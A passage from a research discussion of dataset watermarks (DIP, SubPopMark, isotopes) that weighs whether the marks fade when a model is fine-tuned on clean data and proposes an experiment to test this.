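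These results don't show whether DIP would survive later fine-tuning on clean data. During the original training, soft DIP's mix of correctly and falsely labelled copies keeps the target label's probability near 0.25, but clean data contains no such copies to keep it there. If fine-tuning raised the odds of the true label over the target tenfold, the target's probability would fall from 0.25 to about 0.03. A test that requires a large rise in that probability would then fail to detect the mark, even if a more sensitive test could still detect it.

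### What decides whether a mark fades

The best explanation of these results seems to be that a mark fades when clean data trains the model to respond differently to it. If the mark is an unusual word in generated text, this happens wherever clean text uses an ordinary word instead. It rarely happens with a distinctive pattern in an image, because clean photographs contain almost nothing similar. Faint patterns and stylistic marks may fall in between, since the network may detect them with features it also uses for clean data.

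Whether marks survive probably also depends on how similar the new data is to the old. Isotopes outlasted the model's knowledge of their classes when the new data was faces, whereas text marks mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on real data, apparently for the same tasks. But those experiments also used different kinds of model and mark. In the contrastive-learning study, which used the same pretraining for both new datasets, neither dataset consistently preserved the marks better.

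The effect of training length is even less clear. Dai et al. and Liu et al. report the signal after fine-tuning, but not after each pass. A mark that survives a short adaptation to a new task might not survive years of regular updates. A trainer who tries to remove a mark may also succeed, especially if they can accept some loss of accuracy.

The owner's statistical test may miss a mark that has faded during fine-tuning on unmarked data. Her false positive rate stays valid however long the fine-tuning lasts, provided she drew the mark at random and ranks it among unused candidates. Any reference models would need pretraining and fine-tuning similar to the suspect model's, or she may mistake an effect of the new data for a trace of her own data.

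Nobody has published a fine-tuning test of SubPopMark, although Liang and colleagues want the signal to remain reliable "across diverse training conditions".

Fine-tuning would probably weaken the signal, because the model would make fewer mistakes for the marker to correct. In the CIFAR-10 example, the shared marker added about 24 percentage points to accuracy. If fine-tuning on real photographs raised clean accuracy to 90%, the marker could add at most 10 points, even if the model retained it perfectly. The owner might do better to measure the probability the model assigns to the true label, which can rise without changing the model's answer.

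SubPopMark's test may not work if the model is moved to a new task. The test adds the pattern for each image's true class, and a model that now recognises vehicles may have no classes in common with the marked dataset. The owner would need a test like the one for contrastive learning, which checks for any shared response to a pattern.

An experiment could settle much of this, and it would take little compute because distilled datasets are small. Researchers could train one group of models on the marked distilled images and another on the unmarked ones, fine-tune both on the same real photographs, and compare their confidence in the true label after every pass.
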